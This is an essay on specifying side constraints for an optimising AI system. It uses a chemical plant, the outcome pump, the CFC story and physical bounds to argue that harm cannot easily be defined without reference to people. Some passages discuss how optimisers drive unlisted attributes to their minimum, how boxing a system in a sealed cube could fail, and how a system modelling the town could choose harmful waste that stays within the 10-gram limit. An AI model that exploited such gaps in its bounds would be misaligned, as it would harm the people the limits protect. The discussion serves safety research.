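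The guide recommends avoiding "safe" as a description where possible, because people take it as a promise that nothing can go wrong. It suggests replacing "safe floor-covering" with "slip resistant floor-covering", which is much closer to a neutral term because a laboratory can measure friction. Choosing that replacement required knowing that people fear slipping on floors. "Unacceptable byproduct" is harder to replace because it doesn't indicate what harm the byproduct might cause.

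### Whether harmful things share a physical feature

Jerry Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974) gives a general reason to doubt that harmful events share some physical feature that could stand in for the word "harmful". The paper argues that economics and psychology do not reduce to physics. Economists make generalisations about monetary exchange, such as Gresham's law that bad money drives out good. Every exchange is a physical event, but people might hand over strings of shell beads, hand over dollar bills or sign a cheque. A physical description of all these exchanges would be a long list joined by "or", and physicists would have no use for it as a category. Philosophers call this multiple realisation, because many different physical states can realise the same higher-level state.

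Harm, like money, seems to have no physical property common to all its instances, so someone using only physics could not extend a list of examples. Carbon monoxide kills by taking the place of oxygen in the blood. Nitrogen, which makes up most of the air, is normally harmless, but a large leak in a closed room suffocates people. A loud bang can deafen someone, and people can die because an alarm fails to sound. A few milligrams of ink in a forged letter can end a career.

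Harm can still depend entirely on physical facts. If two situations matched in every physical detail, including the people in them and their histories, they would presumably involve the same amount of harm. Fodor argues only that harmful situations need not form a category in physics.

Bernard Williams and John McDowell made a related point about evaluative words. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams called concepts such as treachery, brutality and courage "thick" because they both describe and evaluate. Calling an attack brutal gives some idea of what happened and also condemns it. "Wrong" is thin because it condemns while describing hardly anything. "Harmful" and "disruptive" are plausibly thick, and "unacceptable" is close to thin. Williams thought that an outsider could learn to predict how a community uses a thick concept without sharing its values, but only by grasping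 imaginatively what the concept is for. That takes some understanding of the people, which the chemist lacks.

In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), McDowell doubted that a concept like brutality always splits into a plain description and an attitude towards whatever fits it. If it did, an outsider could learn the description, ignore the attitude and still apply the word correctly. But the things people call brutal may have nothing in common except that they merit the word, in which case even a long list of examples would not enable an outsider to tell what else is brutal. Philosophers now call such a concept "shapeless" at the descriptive level.

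Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that people learn evaluative words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. If the examples had no pattern in common, it would be hard to explain how anyone managed this. The pattern may be too complicated to write down. People recognise their friends' faces without being able to define them, and neural networks can recognise cats in photographs without being given a definition of a cat.

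This is a good reply to the claim that harm has no pattern, but it doesn't make harm neutral. A child who learns the word "harm" already knows what it is like to be hurt and to lose things. A neural network trained on accident reports gets its labels from people, and its answers count as right only if they match what people would judge on reflection. The network may classify harm very accurately, but in learning to do so it has learnt something about humans, so unlike the chemist, it is no longer ignorant of them.

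Shapelessness is also a much less convincing claim about bodies than about values. Human skin burns at about the same temperature in everyone, and everyone needs oxygen. A physiologist could cover a large share of serious injuries with a fairly short list of conditions, such as torn or burnt tissue, too little oxygen in the blood, and a core temperature that is too high or too low. The list is still human-relative, because these conditions belong together only as ways that human bodies fail, but it is stable enough to turn into tables of concentrations and temperatures. No such list exists for "unacceptable", which people apply to things as different as a smell, a one-in-a-thousand risk of explosion, and working on a Sunday.

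Harm includes more than bodily injury, and some injuries are not harmful on balance. Surgeons cut patients open to treat them, and people pay to be tattooed. Recognising these exceptions requires knowing what the patient would have suffered without surgery, or what the customer wanted.

### From bodies to institutions

The table lists the terms in rough order of how much one has to know about people to apply them. The last column gives a change that could affect whether each term applies, even if the plant kept running exactly as before.

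| Term | Knowledge needed | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic, injurious | How human bodies work | A new operator has a severe allergy |
| Harmful on balance | Also what people want, and what would have happened otherwise | The people affected turn out to want the change |
| Disruptive | People's routines, plans and expectations | A school opens across the road |
| Waste | What holders do with a material, what buyers want and what the law requires | The only buyer goes bankrupt |
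| Unacceptable | What a society values, and how it weighs risk against cost | A cheaper safety valve comes on the market |

The order is only approximate in the middle, since a firm's plans are no simpler than a town's. The place of "harm" in it also depends on who defines the word. ISO/IEC's definition includes damage to property, so even an engineer's sense of "harm" depends on who legally owns what, as well as on injury to the body. An engineer could narrow "harm" to "injury", which physiologists can largely translate into measurements, but a process that ruined every house in the town without hurting anyone would then meet the safety constraint.

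## Why a constraint covers more than any list of variables

According to the argument's third premise, no finite list could replace the side constraints, even if physiologists, surveyors and lawyers had translated every harm on record, from burns to ruined houses, into a neutral definition.

### Two logical forms

The target and the constraints of the chemical plant differ in form:

- Target: the yield is at least 90 per cent.
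- Constraint: no side effect of the process, whatever it may be, is bad.

The target specifies a value for one variable. A more demanding customer might specify values for ten, but the list would still be finite. The constraint lists no variables, and any bad side effect violates it. To show that a process satisfies the constraint, someone would have to check every side effect, including those nobody has thought of.

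Statements about "all" or "no" things of some kind can be neutral. The chemist could check that no pipe in the plant is hotter than 80 °C by walking round with a thermometer, because the plant has a known number of pipes. The chemist couldn't check for side effects in the same way, because nobody knows how many there are to check.

Suppose the experts' list has 500 entries, and engineers replace "without harming anyone" with "without any of the 500". The new clause is neutral, but it means the same as the old one only if the list includes every harm. The chemist can't check whether it does, because that is a claim about harm, and the experts can't either, because they listed only harms that have already happened or that somebody has imagined. The third premise would therefore hold even if each harm were easy to define.

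A table of drinking-water limits covers only the substances it lists. Manufacturers have made PFAS, a family of very persistent fluorine compounds, since the 1940s, but the European Union first limited them in drinking water in a 2020 directive. Until then, water containing a lot of PFAS could meet every limit in the EU's table.

### The outcome pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines an "outcome pump", a device that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. Its user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and the user's elderly mother is trapped inside. The pump doesn't understand English, so the user identifies the mother with a photograph and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body high into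 the air.

The target was a distance, a neutral quantity, and the pump achieved it. The user had not specified that she should be alive and well, which a human rescuer would not need to be told. The user could forbid outcomes that scatter the building over a wide area, but she might still fall from a window and break her neck. Further patches would have to cover burns, terror, and perhaps the death of the family dog.

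The pump also has an emergency button, and the pump is built to avoid almost any future in which the user presses it. A button press is a neutral physical event, but it could signal anything the user objects to, whether or not it was on a list. The constraint can still be met when the outcome is terrible. In the story, a burning beam kills the user before they can reach the button.

Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". That seems too strong, since a firefighter whose morals differed a good deal from the user's would still carry the mother out alive. Yudkowsky also accepts that a finite description of human judgement exists in principle, even if it is very long. If so, the third premise, that no finite list could be sufficient, is also too strong. The example supports a weaker version, that nobody could write such a list and know it to be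 complete. This is enough for the argument, because engineers can only use lists that somebody has written.

A large language model would recognize that nobody wants to be rescued like this. But Yudkowsky added a note in May 2024 saying that the story is about how much a system would have to value, or have in its objective, before its results were safe, and was never about whether an AI could understand human values. A system without human models lacks both the understanding and the values, so it is closer to the pump than a language model is.

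### Two strawberries and nothing else

Another of Yudkowsky's examples has a harder target and a four-word constraint. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes it as an AI that must place on a plate two strawberries that are identical down to the cellular level, "and do nothing else". The target is nearly neutral, because a biologist with a strawberry's genome and a good microscope could compare the two fruits cell by cell without knowing that people eat them.

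"Do nothing else" has to mean "do nothing else of any importance", because taken literally it forbids the task. The system can't put anything on a plate without using power, warming the room and moving some air. Naiff and Goel point out that every action rearranges a vast number of atoms and that most of these changes are insignificant, so a useful definition of impact depends on which changes humans care about.

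Several researchers argued about this in the comments under Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022). Rob Bensinger of MIRI thought it vastly easier to get an AI to copy strawberries safely than to get it to carry out what humanity would want on reflection. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of alignment, suspected the reverse might be true. She expected a given agent's utility function to be a natural concept with a fairly short mathematical description, but argued that putting a strawberry on a plate "without undesirable side effects" is not a natural concept, because "undesirable side effects" contains so much complexity.

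Yudkowsky replied that learning what people want would be very hard, partly because an advanced system could fool the people whose ratings it learns from. But John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought limited impact couldn't realistically be defined without "an awful lot of values information", such as which changes to the world people care about. Bensinger suspected that engineers could get by with less of this information if they restricted what the system thinks about, for instance to a small volume of space. He accepted that even the strawberry task means giving the system some human values. They disagreed about how much information about people "do nothing else" requires, but none of them claimed that it could be done without any.

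Kosoy's alternative would not suit engineers who want to keep models of people out of the system. In her proposal, the AI works out which programs the universe was running before anyone switched the AI on, identifies the agents among them, and infers their utility functions. If this worked, "what people want" would have a definition in mathematics and physics, and the chemist could in principle apply it. But a system that applied it would contain a detailed model of human preferences, with the problems with audits and bugs that such models bring.

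### Variables missing from the score

These stories show omissions going wrong, but they don't show how often to expect it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, identify conditions under which it always happens. They make these assumptions:

- People care about L attributes of the world, each measured so that more is better. Their utility U rises whenever any attribute rises.
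- Resources are limited. A function C measures how much a state of the world uses, it also rises with every attribute, and only states with C ≤ 0 are possible.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The system's score depends on only some of the attributes, and the system raises this score as far as it will go.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the score ends up at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the score, so the state would not be final.

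Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content, which has four attributes. A chemical plant can make do with three: product P, cleanliness of the river R, and quiet at night Q, each with a minimum of 0. Let utility be P + R + Q, and let the resource limit be P² + R² + Q² ≤ 81. The system's score is P alone. It might move through these states, all of which use up the whole budget:

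| Product | River | Quiet | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 13 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 15 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 15 |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 13 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

At first the system helps, because the plant was making very little. Anyone who judged it by the first few steps would be pleased. By the end, people are worse off than when it started, because the river is filthy and they can't sleep.

Suppose the engineers then add a side constraint that R must be at least 4. The system keeps R at exactly 4, lets Q fall to 0 and raises P to √65, or about 8.1. Utility is 12.1, still below the original 13. If they add the same constraint for Q, the system settles at P = 7, Q = 4 and R = 4, with a utility of 15. The constraints work well once the list is complete, but until then the system puts the whole loss on whatever the list omits.

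The losses in this example are modest because the river and the quiet can't fall below 0. The second theorem covers cases where they can fall much further. It requires, roughly, that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimisation then takes utility below any given level, provided that a missing attribute can fall low enough. For example, if the resource limit is changed to e<sup>P</sup> + e<sup>R</sup> + e<sup>Q</sup> ≤ 30, a system that starts at about 2.3 on each attribute, with a utility of 6.9, can raise P only to 3.4, however far it lowers R and Q. If R and Q can fall to −100, the system will lower them that far to gain 1.1 in P, and utility will fall to about −197.

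The model assumes that attributes always compete for resources. In a real plant they sometimes improve together, since a higher yield leaves less waste to pour into the river. But once engineers have made all the improvements that require no trade-off, improving one attribute further means making another worse.

Even a complete list may not be enough if the system can trade its items against each other. Neth objected that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only scores that leave attributes out. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) take up this criticism and study scores that include every attribute but weigh them wrongly. In the plant, a score of 10P + R + Q is highest when P is 8.9 and the other two are 0.9 each, which gives a utility of 10.7. More generally, they prove that for any state in which nobody can improve one attribute without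 worsening another, some such score leads the system to that state, or so close that the difference doesn't matter. This is true even of the state of this kind that people like least. This is another reason to treat the river and the quiet as constraints, with minimum levels that the system can't trade away for more product.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the problem disappears if the system holds every missing attribute at its starting value. Gains in the score are then gains in utility. But they expect this to be difficult in practice, because the set of attributes to hold fixed is presumably large and nobody knows what is in it. "Keep everything else that matters the same" has the same logical form as the constraint it would replace. (Penalising all change, whether it matters or not, is a different proposal.)

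### A safe refrigerant

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) met their inventors' safety constraints. Refrigerators in the 1920s ran on gases such as ammonia, methyl chloride and sulphur dioxide, which poisoned people when they leaked. Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors looked for a substance that boiled at a suitable temperature and was neither toxic nor flammable. They found dichlorodifluoromethane, which boils at about −30 °C. In 1930 Midgley demonstrated its safety to an audience of chemists by breathing in a lungful and blowing out a candle with it.

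In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere. There, strong ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms, which react with ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged, so a single atom can repeat the cycle and destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed in Montreal to cut CFC production.

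The concentration of ozone 20 km up is a neutral variable, which the chemist could measure. Midgley's team could easily have defined a limit on it in their specification, but they left it out because nobody had connected ozone with refrigerators. The constraints they did list made matters worse, because the chemical stability that kept CFCs from burning or poisoning anyone also let them reach the stratosphere intact.

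Midgley and his colleagues had the ordinary human understanding of harm, but they lacked the atmospheric chemistry to foresee the loss of ozone. An AI system with an excellent model of the atmosphere and none of people might have predicted that loss before anyone built a factory. It would also have predicted thousands of other changes, such as a little more fluorine in the rain, and it could not have told from the chemistry alone that the ozone loss was the one to worry about. Recognizing that requires knowing that people get skin cancer from ultraviolet light.

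Manufacturers later replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which contain no chlorine and don't deplete the ozone layer. But over a century, common ones trap more than a thousand times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2016, governments agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons too.

### Mild optimisation

Perhaps the outcome pump blows up the building only because its user's request is so extreme. Firefighters carry people out of burning buildings far more often than explosions throw them out. If the user had asked for the mother to be outside within twenty minutes, most qualifying futures would presumably have been ordinary rescues. An explosion becomes likely only with a request such as moving her 100 metres in five seconds. On this view, omissions are dangerous only when a system optimises hard enough to reach outcomes that almost never happen otherwise.

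Cross and colleagues suggest designs that limit this pressure, such as the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from the best few per cent of a pool of ordinary options, rather than always choosing the one with the highest score. Suppose human chemists might propose 10,000 processes for the compound, and one of them causes a serious harm that nobody listed. If that process has the highest yield, a system that maximises yield is certain to choose it, while a quantilizer that draws from the best 1 per cent has a one in 100 chance of choosing it.

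This would make many incomplete specifications much safer, but the safety comes from the pool. Most of the 10,000 processes are harmless because the chemists who thought of them didn't want to hurt anyone, and left out the dangerous ones without writing down why. These human examples supply the constraint that the specification is missing. We would have no reason to expect most random arrangements of pipes and valves to be harmless.

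The protection also shrinks as the target gets harder. If only one ordinary process in 10,000 reaches a yield of 90 per cent, selecting for that yield can multiply the risk of an unlisted harm by up to 10,000. People want powerful AI systems largely for targets that ordinary methods hardly ever reach, such as copying a strawberry cell by cell, which no one has ever done.

The plant's target is only a threshold, so the system has no reason to push the yield beyond 90 per cent. This removes the pressure that drives the missing attributes down in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, but it doesn't protect those attributes. If the target in the three-attribute example is a P of at least 4, the state with a clean river and quiet nights (4, 4, 7) meets it, and so does the state with neither (4, 0, 0).

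CFCs don't fit this objection well. A few chemists picked a good refrigerant by ordinary methods, without extreme optimisation, and the harm came from the quantity that industry later made.

### Incomplete specifications that do no harm

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an incomplete specification is not necessarily unsafe. In their account, it has a consequential defect only if at least one of the options that score highest on it is unacceptable to people. Even then, other safeguards may stop the system from choosing that option or carrying it out.

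Take three processes and a specification that asks for the highest yield and leaves out noise:

- Process D: yield 92 per cent, 85 decibels at the nearest house.
- Process E: yield 94 per cent, 40 decibels.
- Process F: yield 97 per cent, 45 decibels.

The system picks F, and the neighbours sleep. The specification is incomplete, but the omission makes no difference.

Sienicki and Sienicki are right about this, and their criterion defines a bad specification better than a missing variable does. It also suggests that most omissions are harmless, which must be true because every specification leaves out almost everything. But applying the criterion requires knowledge of the second set. Whoever declares F acceptable must have thought of noise and must know that 45 decibels is tolerable at night and 85 is not. A threshold target takes longer to check, because all three options that reach 90 per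 cent count as equally good and the system may return any of them, including D.

Engineers can check the one process the system returns for problems, which is much easier than listing everything that could be wrong with any process. They apply the constraint after the design is finished, and the system needs no human categories. This works only if they can recognise the harm when they look, and people took more than forty years to recognise the harm from CFCs.

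### Narrow domains

Engineers could check every side effect of an AI system in a small enough domain, and a system that works only on chemistry might seem to have few to check. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with two trains and two switches, which has four possible settings. The trains crash if both turn. An AI whose values match people's on three of the four settings can still rate the crash highest, but an engineer can find the mistake by looking at all four. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 settings, too many to check by hand. A computer could check them easily once someone had specified what counts as a crash.

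The junction is manageable because Cross and colleagues decided that only the positions of the trains count, but a chemical process has no such boundary. Restricting a system to chemistry limits its knowledge and its tasks, but not where the results of its work end up. Wentworth made the same point about the small volume of space, saying that a system that built advanced machinery there and ignored everything outside would probably release enormous amounts of waste heat.

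The objection is sounder for some domains than for others. A system that proves theorems has hardly any side effects beyond its electricity use, at least until someone applies the theorems. But a plant that takes in 100 kg of feed a day has to send out at least that much as product or waste, which ends up in places where people live.

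## Replacing a constraint with a physical bound

Engineers can set a physical limit well short of anything dangerous, which keeps a process away from harm without requiring them to define harm. In return, they must accept that the limit also rules out some safe conditions. This is the main reply to the argument that side constraints bring human categories back into a technical task.

The reply involves three sets of outcomes:

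- **T:** outcomes that reach the target.
- **H:** harmful outcomes.
- **B:** outcomes that the bound allows.

The bound is safe if B and H have no outcome in common (B ∩ H = ∅), and usable if B and T have at least one in common (B ∩ T ≠ ∅). Staying within a safe bound avoids harm, but a process can exceed it and still hurt nobody, because neither condition requires B to contain all the harmless outcomes.

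Suppose that the plant may release at most 10 grams a day of substances that aren't on an approved list, and that the system has four processes to choose from:

| Process | Yield | Unlisted substances released per day | Harmful? | Within the bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 97% | 4 kg of a toxic solvent | Yes | No |
| L | 94% | 2 kg of chalk | No | No |
| M | 92% | 5 g of mixed residues | No | Yes |
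| N | 85% | None | No | Yes |

Only M both reaches the 90 per cent target and stays within the bound. The bound also rules out L, which is harmless, so the customer loses two points of yield.

Forgetting an item is less dangerous with a list of permitted things than with a list of forbidden things. If engineers forget to permit the plant to release chalk, the system has to keep the chalk on site, whereas if they forget to forbid a poison, the system may release it. A list of permitted things also doesn't require anyone to imagine every harm in advance, which nobody can do, according to the argument's third premise.

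But an outcome includes everything that happens, and the bound covers only part of it. Process M could release 5 grams of residue and also vibrate enough to bring down nearby chimneys. For B and H to share no outcomes, the bounded quantities have to cover every way the process could hurt someone.

### Music below 80 decibels

David Dalrymple, a researcher at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency who writes online as davidad, suggests that people without a deep understanding of music can be confident that their hearing is safe if the sound stays below 80 decibels. Kolly and Segerie report this example in *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*. The bound needs only one quantity, a pressure variation of about 0.2 pascals, which the chemist who has never heard of humans could check with a microphone.

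In this example, the target is human-relative and the constraint is physical, the opposite of the arrangement in the original argument. The constraint is easier to state than the target, as with the tasty sauce and its limit on salt.

A loudness limit can protect hearing because sound damages hearing only through the pressure that reaches the ear. Music can cause harm in other ways. A bass line at 60 decibels can keep a neighbour awake, an overloaded amplifier can catch fire, and a recording of someone shouting "fire" in a crowded theatre could get people trampled. Engineers could address the first two with a night-time noise limit and a fuse, but no loudness limit could block the recording without also blocking harmless music at the same volume.

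The bound also excludes harmless sound. An orchestra can go well above 80 decibels for a few seconds without hurting anyone, and an audience at a Mahler symphony would notice if the orchestra stayed below that limit.

Dalrymple hopes that such limits could prevent catastrophe without a full account of human values. Kolly and Segerie report that he expects them to work for a few weeks, until people find something better, and warn that relying on them for decades could be risky. In his plan, language models would look for extreme situations in which every stated condition holds and people are still unhappy. Such a situation belongs to both B and H, so finding one proves that the bound is unsafe. If the models find none, that is only weak evidence that the bound is safe, since they may have missed what the engineers missed.

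### Conservative specifications

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) later proposed a more general approach that uses three components to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

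One of their strategies for writing the specification is to use "conservative" conditions that aim to be "sufficient (but not necessary) for safety". Their example is to require that a system has no incentive to influence or learn about any part of the outside world. That would exclude much useful work along with the harm. They add that such conditions have their own difficulties.

They also rank specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each kind would provide if people managed to implement it. The last column below applies this scale to the chemical plant.

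| Level | Kind of specification | Example for the plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Only the yield target |
| 1 | Human judges rate safety by intuition | A panel looks over the design |
| 2 | Natural language, which a black-box AI interprets | "Without harming anyone" |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | At most 10 g of unlisted substances a day |
| 4 | Formal logic, with neural networks linking human concepts to physical states | No outcome that a trained network classes as an injury |
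| 5 | Formal parts that AI writes and people audit | Thousands of limits, each drafted by AI and checked by an engineer |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | A formal definition of harm, covering everyone in the town |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in every context | The same encoding as for any other task |

Most physical bounds belong at level 3. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers routinely write such specifications for automatic controllers, for example to keep robots from colliding or to keep a drone inside a safe region. They expect this to get harder in more open-ended settings. Level 3 ranks below the levels that use human concepts because a limited rule protects only against what it covers. A set of level 3 rules that covered every route to harm would protect better than its rank suggests.

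A bound differs from a proxy, which is an easily measured quantity that usually goes along with harm. Visits to the town's hospital would be a proxy for injuries. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy can track harm well in normal conditions but stop tracking it once a system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A system told to reduce hospital visits could block the road to the hospital. A sufficient bound doesn't rely on a correlation. If B really contains no harmful outcome, no amount of searching within B will find one. If people are wrong about B, a harder search makes the mistake more dangerous because the system is more likely to find a harmful outcome.

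Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a system can satisfy its specification completely, which reduces the pressure to keep optimising. A limit of 10 grams meets this requirement. If the plant releases only 5 grams, the system gains nothing by taking drastic measures to cut that to 4.

In a footnote, they concede that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough for safety. Whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on facts about human cells, which nobody can deduce from physical laws alone. They would fill the gap with observations and cautious treatment of uncertainty. This concession is close to the argument's second premise, though they favour formal guarantees. The plant's bound avoids this problem because it doesn't mention toxicity. Somebody who knew about human cells decided what to put on the approved list, and a chemist can check the releases against it.

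### Bounds for the aspirin plant

A plant that makes aspirin from 100 kg of salicylic acid a day also needs 73.9 kg of acetic anhydride. At a yield of 92 per cent, and leaving aside solvents and catalysts, its daily mass balance is:

| In | kg | Out | kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salicylic acid | 100.0 | Aspirin | 120.0 |
| Acetic anhydride | 73.9 | Acetic acid | 40.0 |
| | | Everything else | 13.9 |
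| **Total** | **173.9** | **Total** | **173.9** |

The engineers don't know what the last 13.9 kg is. It may be unreacted raw material or the product of side reactions that nobody has identified.

The aspirin and the acetic acid leave through the gate in sealed containers. For everything else, the engineers might set limits at the site boundary:

- The chimney and drains may release water, nitrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide, each up to a maximum flow.
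- All other substances together may come to at most 10 grams a day.
- Heat may leave at no more than 100 kilowatts.
- Noise at the fence may not exceed 40 decibels.
- Vibration of the ground at the fence may not exceed 0.3 millimetres per second, which limits the force that reaches the neighbours' foundations.

Choosing good values for the five limits takes knowledge of people, but a chemist could apply the limits without that knowledge. If the plant put the full 100 kilowatts into a stream flowing at 100 litres a second, the water would warm by about a quarter of a degree.

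Suppose the system proposes burning the 13.9 kg of residue. The residue contains only carbon, hydrogen and oxygen, because the raw materials do, so burning it completely produces about 28 kg of carbon dioxide and 6 kg of water, both of which are on the list. To keep the unburnt part below 10 grams, the burner has to destroy 99.93 per cent of the residue. US rules already require hazardous-waste incinerators to destroy 99.99 per cent of the main organic compounds.

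But a hot flame also makes nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine into nitrogen oxides. If the burner produces 150 cubic metres of flue gas a day, with 100 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per cubic metre, it releases 15 grams a day. That exceeds the limit on unlisted substances, so the design fails even if the engineers never thought about nitrogen oxides. It would have passed if the constraint had been a list of forbidden substances that omitted them.

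The limits also have to hold during accidents. A burst tank of acetic anhydride can release everything in it, so the engineers also need to limit how much the site stores. If it stores only one day's supply, no leak can exceed 73.9 kg. The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz summarized the principle as "what you don't have, can't leak". In 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate escaped from a pesticide plant at Bhopal in India and killed thousands of people. The plant had been storing tonnes of the chemical, even though it was an intermediate that the plant made and then used up.

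A proof that a design keeps within its limits is only as reliable as the model of the plant it uses. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000 per day, this lower bound is about 69 per cent for ten years of operation. Meters at the outlet help because they can shut the plant down when the model turns out to be wrong.

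### A closed list of channels

Mass and energy are conserved, so whatever enters the site either leaves it or stays there. Outside nuclear reactions, the same is true of the atoms of each element. This is why the engineers could quantify residues they hadn't identified.

Physics also limits how the plant can affect the town. Any physical effect must cross the boundary as matter, as energy (heat, light, radio waves, sound or electricity) or as a force on the ground or the air. An engineer can walk round the fence and account for each of these, much as the chemist could check every pipe in the plant. The third premise is therefore too strong for physical effects that cross a boundary, because a short list of channels covers even the effects that nobody has thought of.

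Harms can't be accounted for in this way. The harm in the town doesn't have to add up to what left the plant, since a gram of one substance can do more damage than a tonne of another. So the list of channels can be complete even when the list of harms that travel along them is not. A bound makes up for this by restricting everything that passes through the channel, whether or not its harms are listed.

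The boundary protects only the people outside it. The operators work inside the fence, so they need a second boundary around the reactor, with its own limits. The engineers also have to limit what the plant takes in, because a factory that released nothing could still stop the town's lifts by drawing all the town's electricity.

An upper limit on noise can't prevent disruption caused by the absence of an effect, such as the missing noon whistle. The engineers could require the plant to keep doing whatever people rely on, but then they would have to find out what that is.

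### Ten grams of the wrong thing

A limit on total mass works badly for substances that are harmful in trace amounts. The European Union limits dioxins in the flue gas of waste incinerators to 0.1 nanograms per cubic metre, with each type of dioxin weighted by its toxicity. If that limit applied to the aspirin plant's burner, its 150 cubic metres of gas a day could carry 15 nanograms of dioxins. The plant is allowed 10 grams of unlisted substances, nearly 700 million times as much.

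Conservation of elements helps a little. Dioxins of this kind contain chlorine, and neither salicylic acid nor acetic anhydride does, so the plant couldn't produce 10 grams of them without bringing in several grams of chlorine. But 15 nanograms of the most toxic dioxin contain only about 7 nanograms of chlorine, and a drop of tap water usually contains far more. No practical limit on chlorine entering the site could therefore rule out the production of 15 nanograms.

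The engineers could instead lower the allowance for all unlisted substances to 15 nanograms a day. That would keep dioxins within their limit, but no chemical plant could meet the allowance, and no instrument could confirm that one had. A grain of table salt weighs several thousand times more than 15 nanograms. The bound would be safe but useless, because B would then contain nothing that reaches the target.

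In practice, engineers would keep the 10-gram limit and add a much lower one for dioxins. They would add it because people already know that dioxins are dangerous, so this part of the specification is again a list of known harms. The remaining gap is still much smaller than before, because the original list missed every unknown harmful substance, while this specification misses only those that are harmful in trace amounts.

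### The product and the design

No usable bound can keep the aspirin inside the plant, because the plant exists to ship it. A day's output of 120 kg makes 400,000 tablets of 300 mg, and a bottle of them can kill a child. Similarly, chlorofluorocarbons would have passed every limit at the factory fence, because they left the site in cylinders as the product.

The engineers can still limit how much product leaves. A plant that makes 120 kg a day produces about 44 tonnes a year. By 1974, industry was making hundreds of thousands of tonnes of chlorofluorocarbons a year. If the world had made only 44 tonnes a year, the ozone layer would have been fine. A limit on quantity therefore protects against slow, cumulative harms that nobody has foreseen, as long as there is only one plant. It offers much less protection against a drug or poison that works in milligrams, because 44 tonnes would be an enormous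 amount.

The limits don't stop anyone from building a second plant, because the AI system produces a design, which people can copy as often as they like. Limits on mass, heat and force also do little to restrict the design itself. Files with instructions for aspirin and for a nerve agent can be the same length and take the same energy to send. A design could also contain a persuasive but false argument that the process is safe.

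*Safe-SDL* (2026), which proposes safety limits for automated laboratories, describes how the chemistry system ChemCrow, as a precaution, checks requests against lists of controlled chemicals, including weapon precursors, before it plans a synthesis. This catches known dangers but misses new poisons because they aren't on any list.

Another precaution is to limit how much information the system may return. If its answer can only be a temperature and a flow rate for equipment that people have already built, it cannot contain a recipe or an argument. This bound is strong, but it also rules out most of the inventive work people would want a powerful system to do.

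### Five cubic feet

In the comments under Yudkowsky's post on AI projects, Rob Bensinger suggested limiting what a system thinks about. It might think only about structures smaller than 10 micrometres, for example, or about the physical state of one particular volume of five cubic feet. Bensinger thought this could remove most of the risk of high-impact actions without anyone having to define "impact" in human terms. He didn't know what research would make it possible, since it means controlling a system's thoughts rather than its outputs.

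John Wentworth objected because he expected a system that built nanotechnology in a one-metre cube to release as much waste heat as a nuclear weapon.

Bensinger agreed that this would be frightening if the system were as intelligent as physics allows. He had in mind a system only somewhat better than human engineers that thinks only about the cube and wants to build one particular machine there. People could put the cube in Antarctica, or perhaps on the Moon, seal it off as well as they could, and watch for toxic waste. They would have a good chance of noticing problems because the system would not have designed its waste to affect the outside world or escape detection. He considered a system that cares only about the cube but thinks about the world around it far more dangerous. He thought other safety measures probably need the limit on thinking, but that the limit is not enough by itself.

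Wentworth's objection applies to a limit on attention alone, and adding a physical bound resolves much of it. If a cable supplies 1 kilowatt, and nothing inside the cube can burn or undergo a nuclear reaction, the cube can't give off more than 1 kilowatt for long, however sophisticated the machinery. The people outside can enforce this limit at the cable, even if the system has no information about it.

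Bensinger's point about waste is a reason to rely more on physical bounds. The aspirin plant is allowed to release 10 grams of unlisted substances a day. If those are whatever the burner happened to leave, they are probably harmless, because most substances don't do much damage in such amounts. But a system that modelled the town and was trying to harm it could choose which substances made up the 10 grams. The limit therefore protects the town much better against accidents than against deliberate harm.

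### Bounds in laboratories

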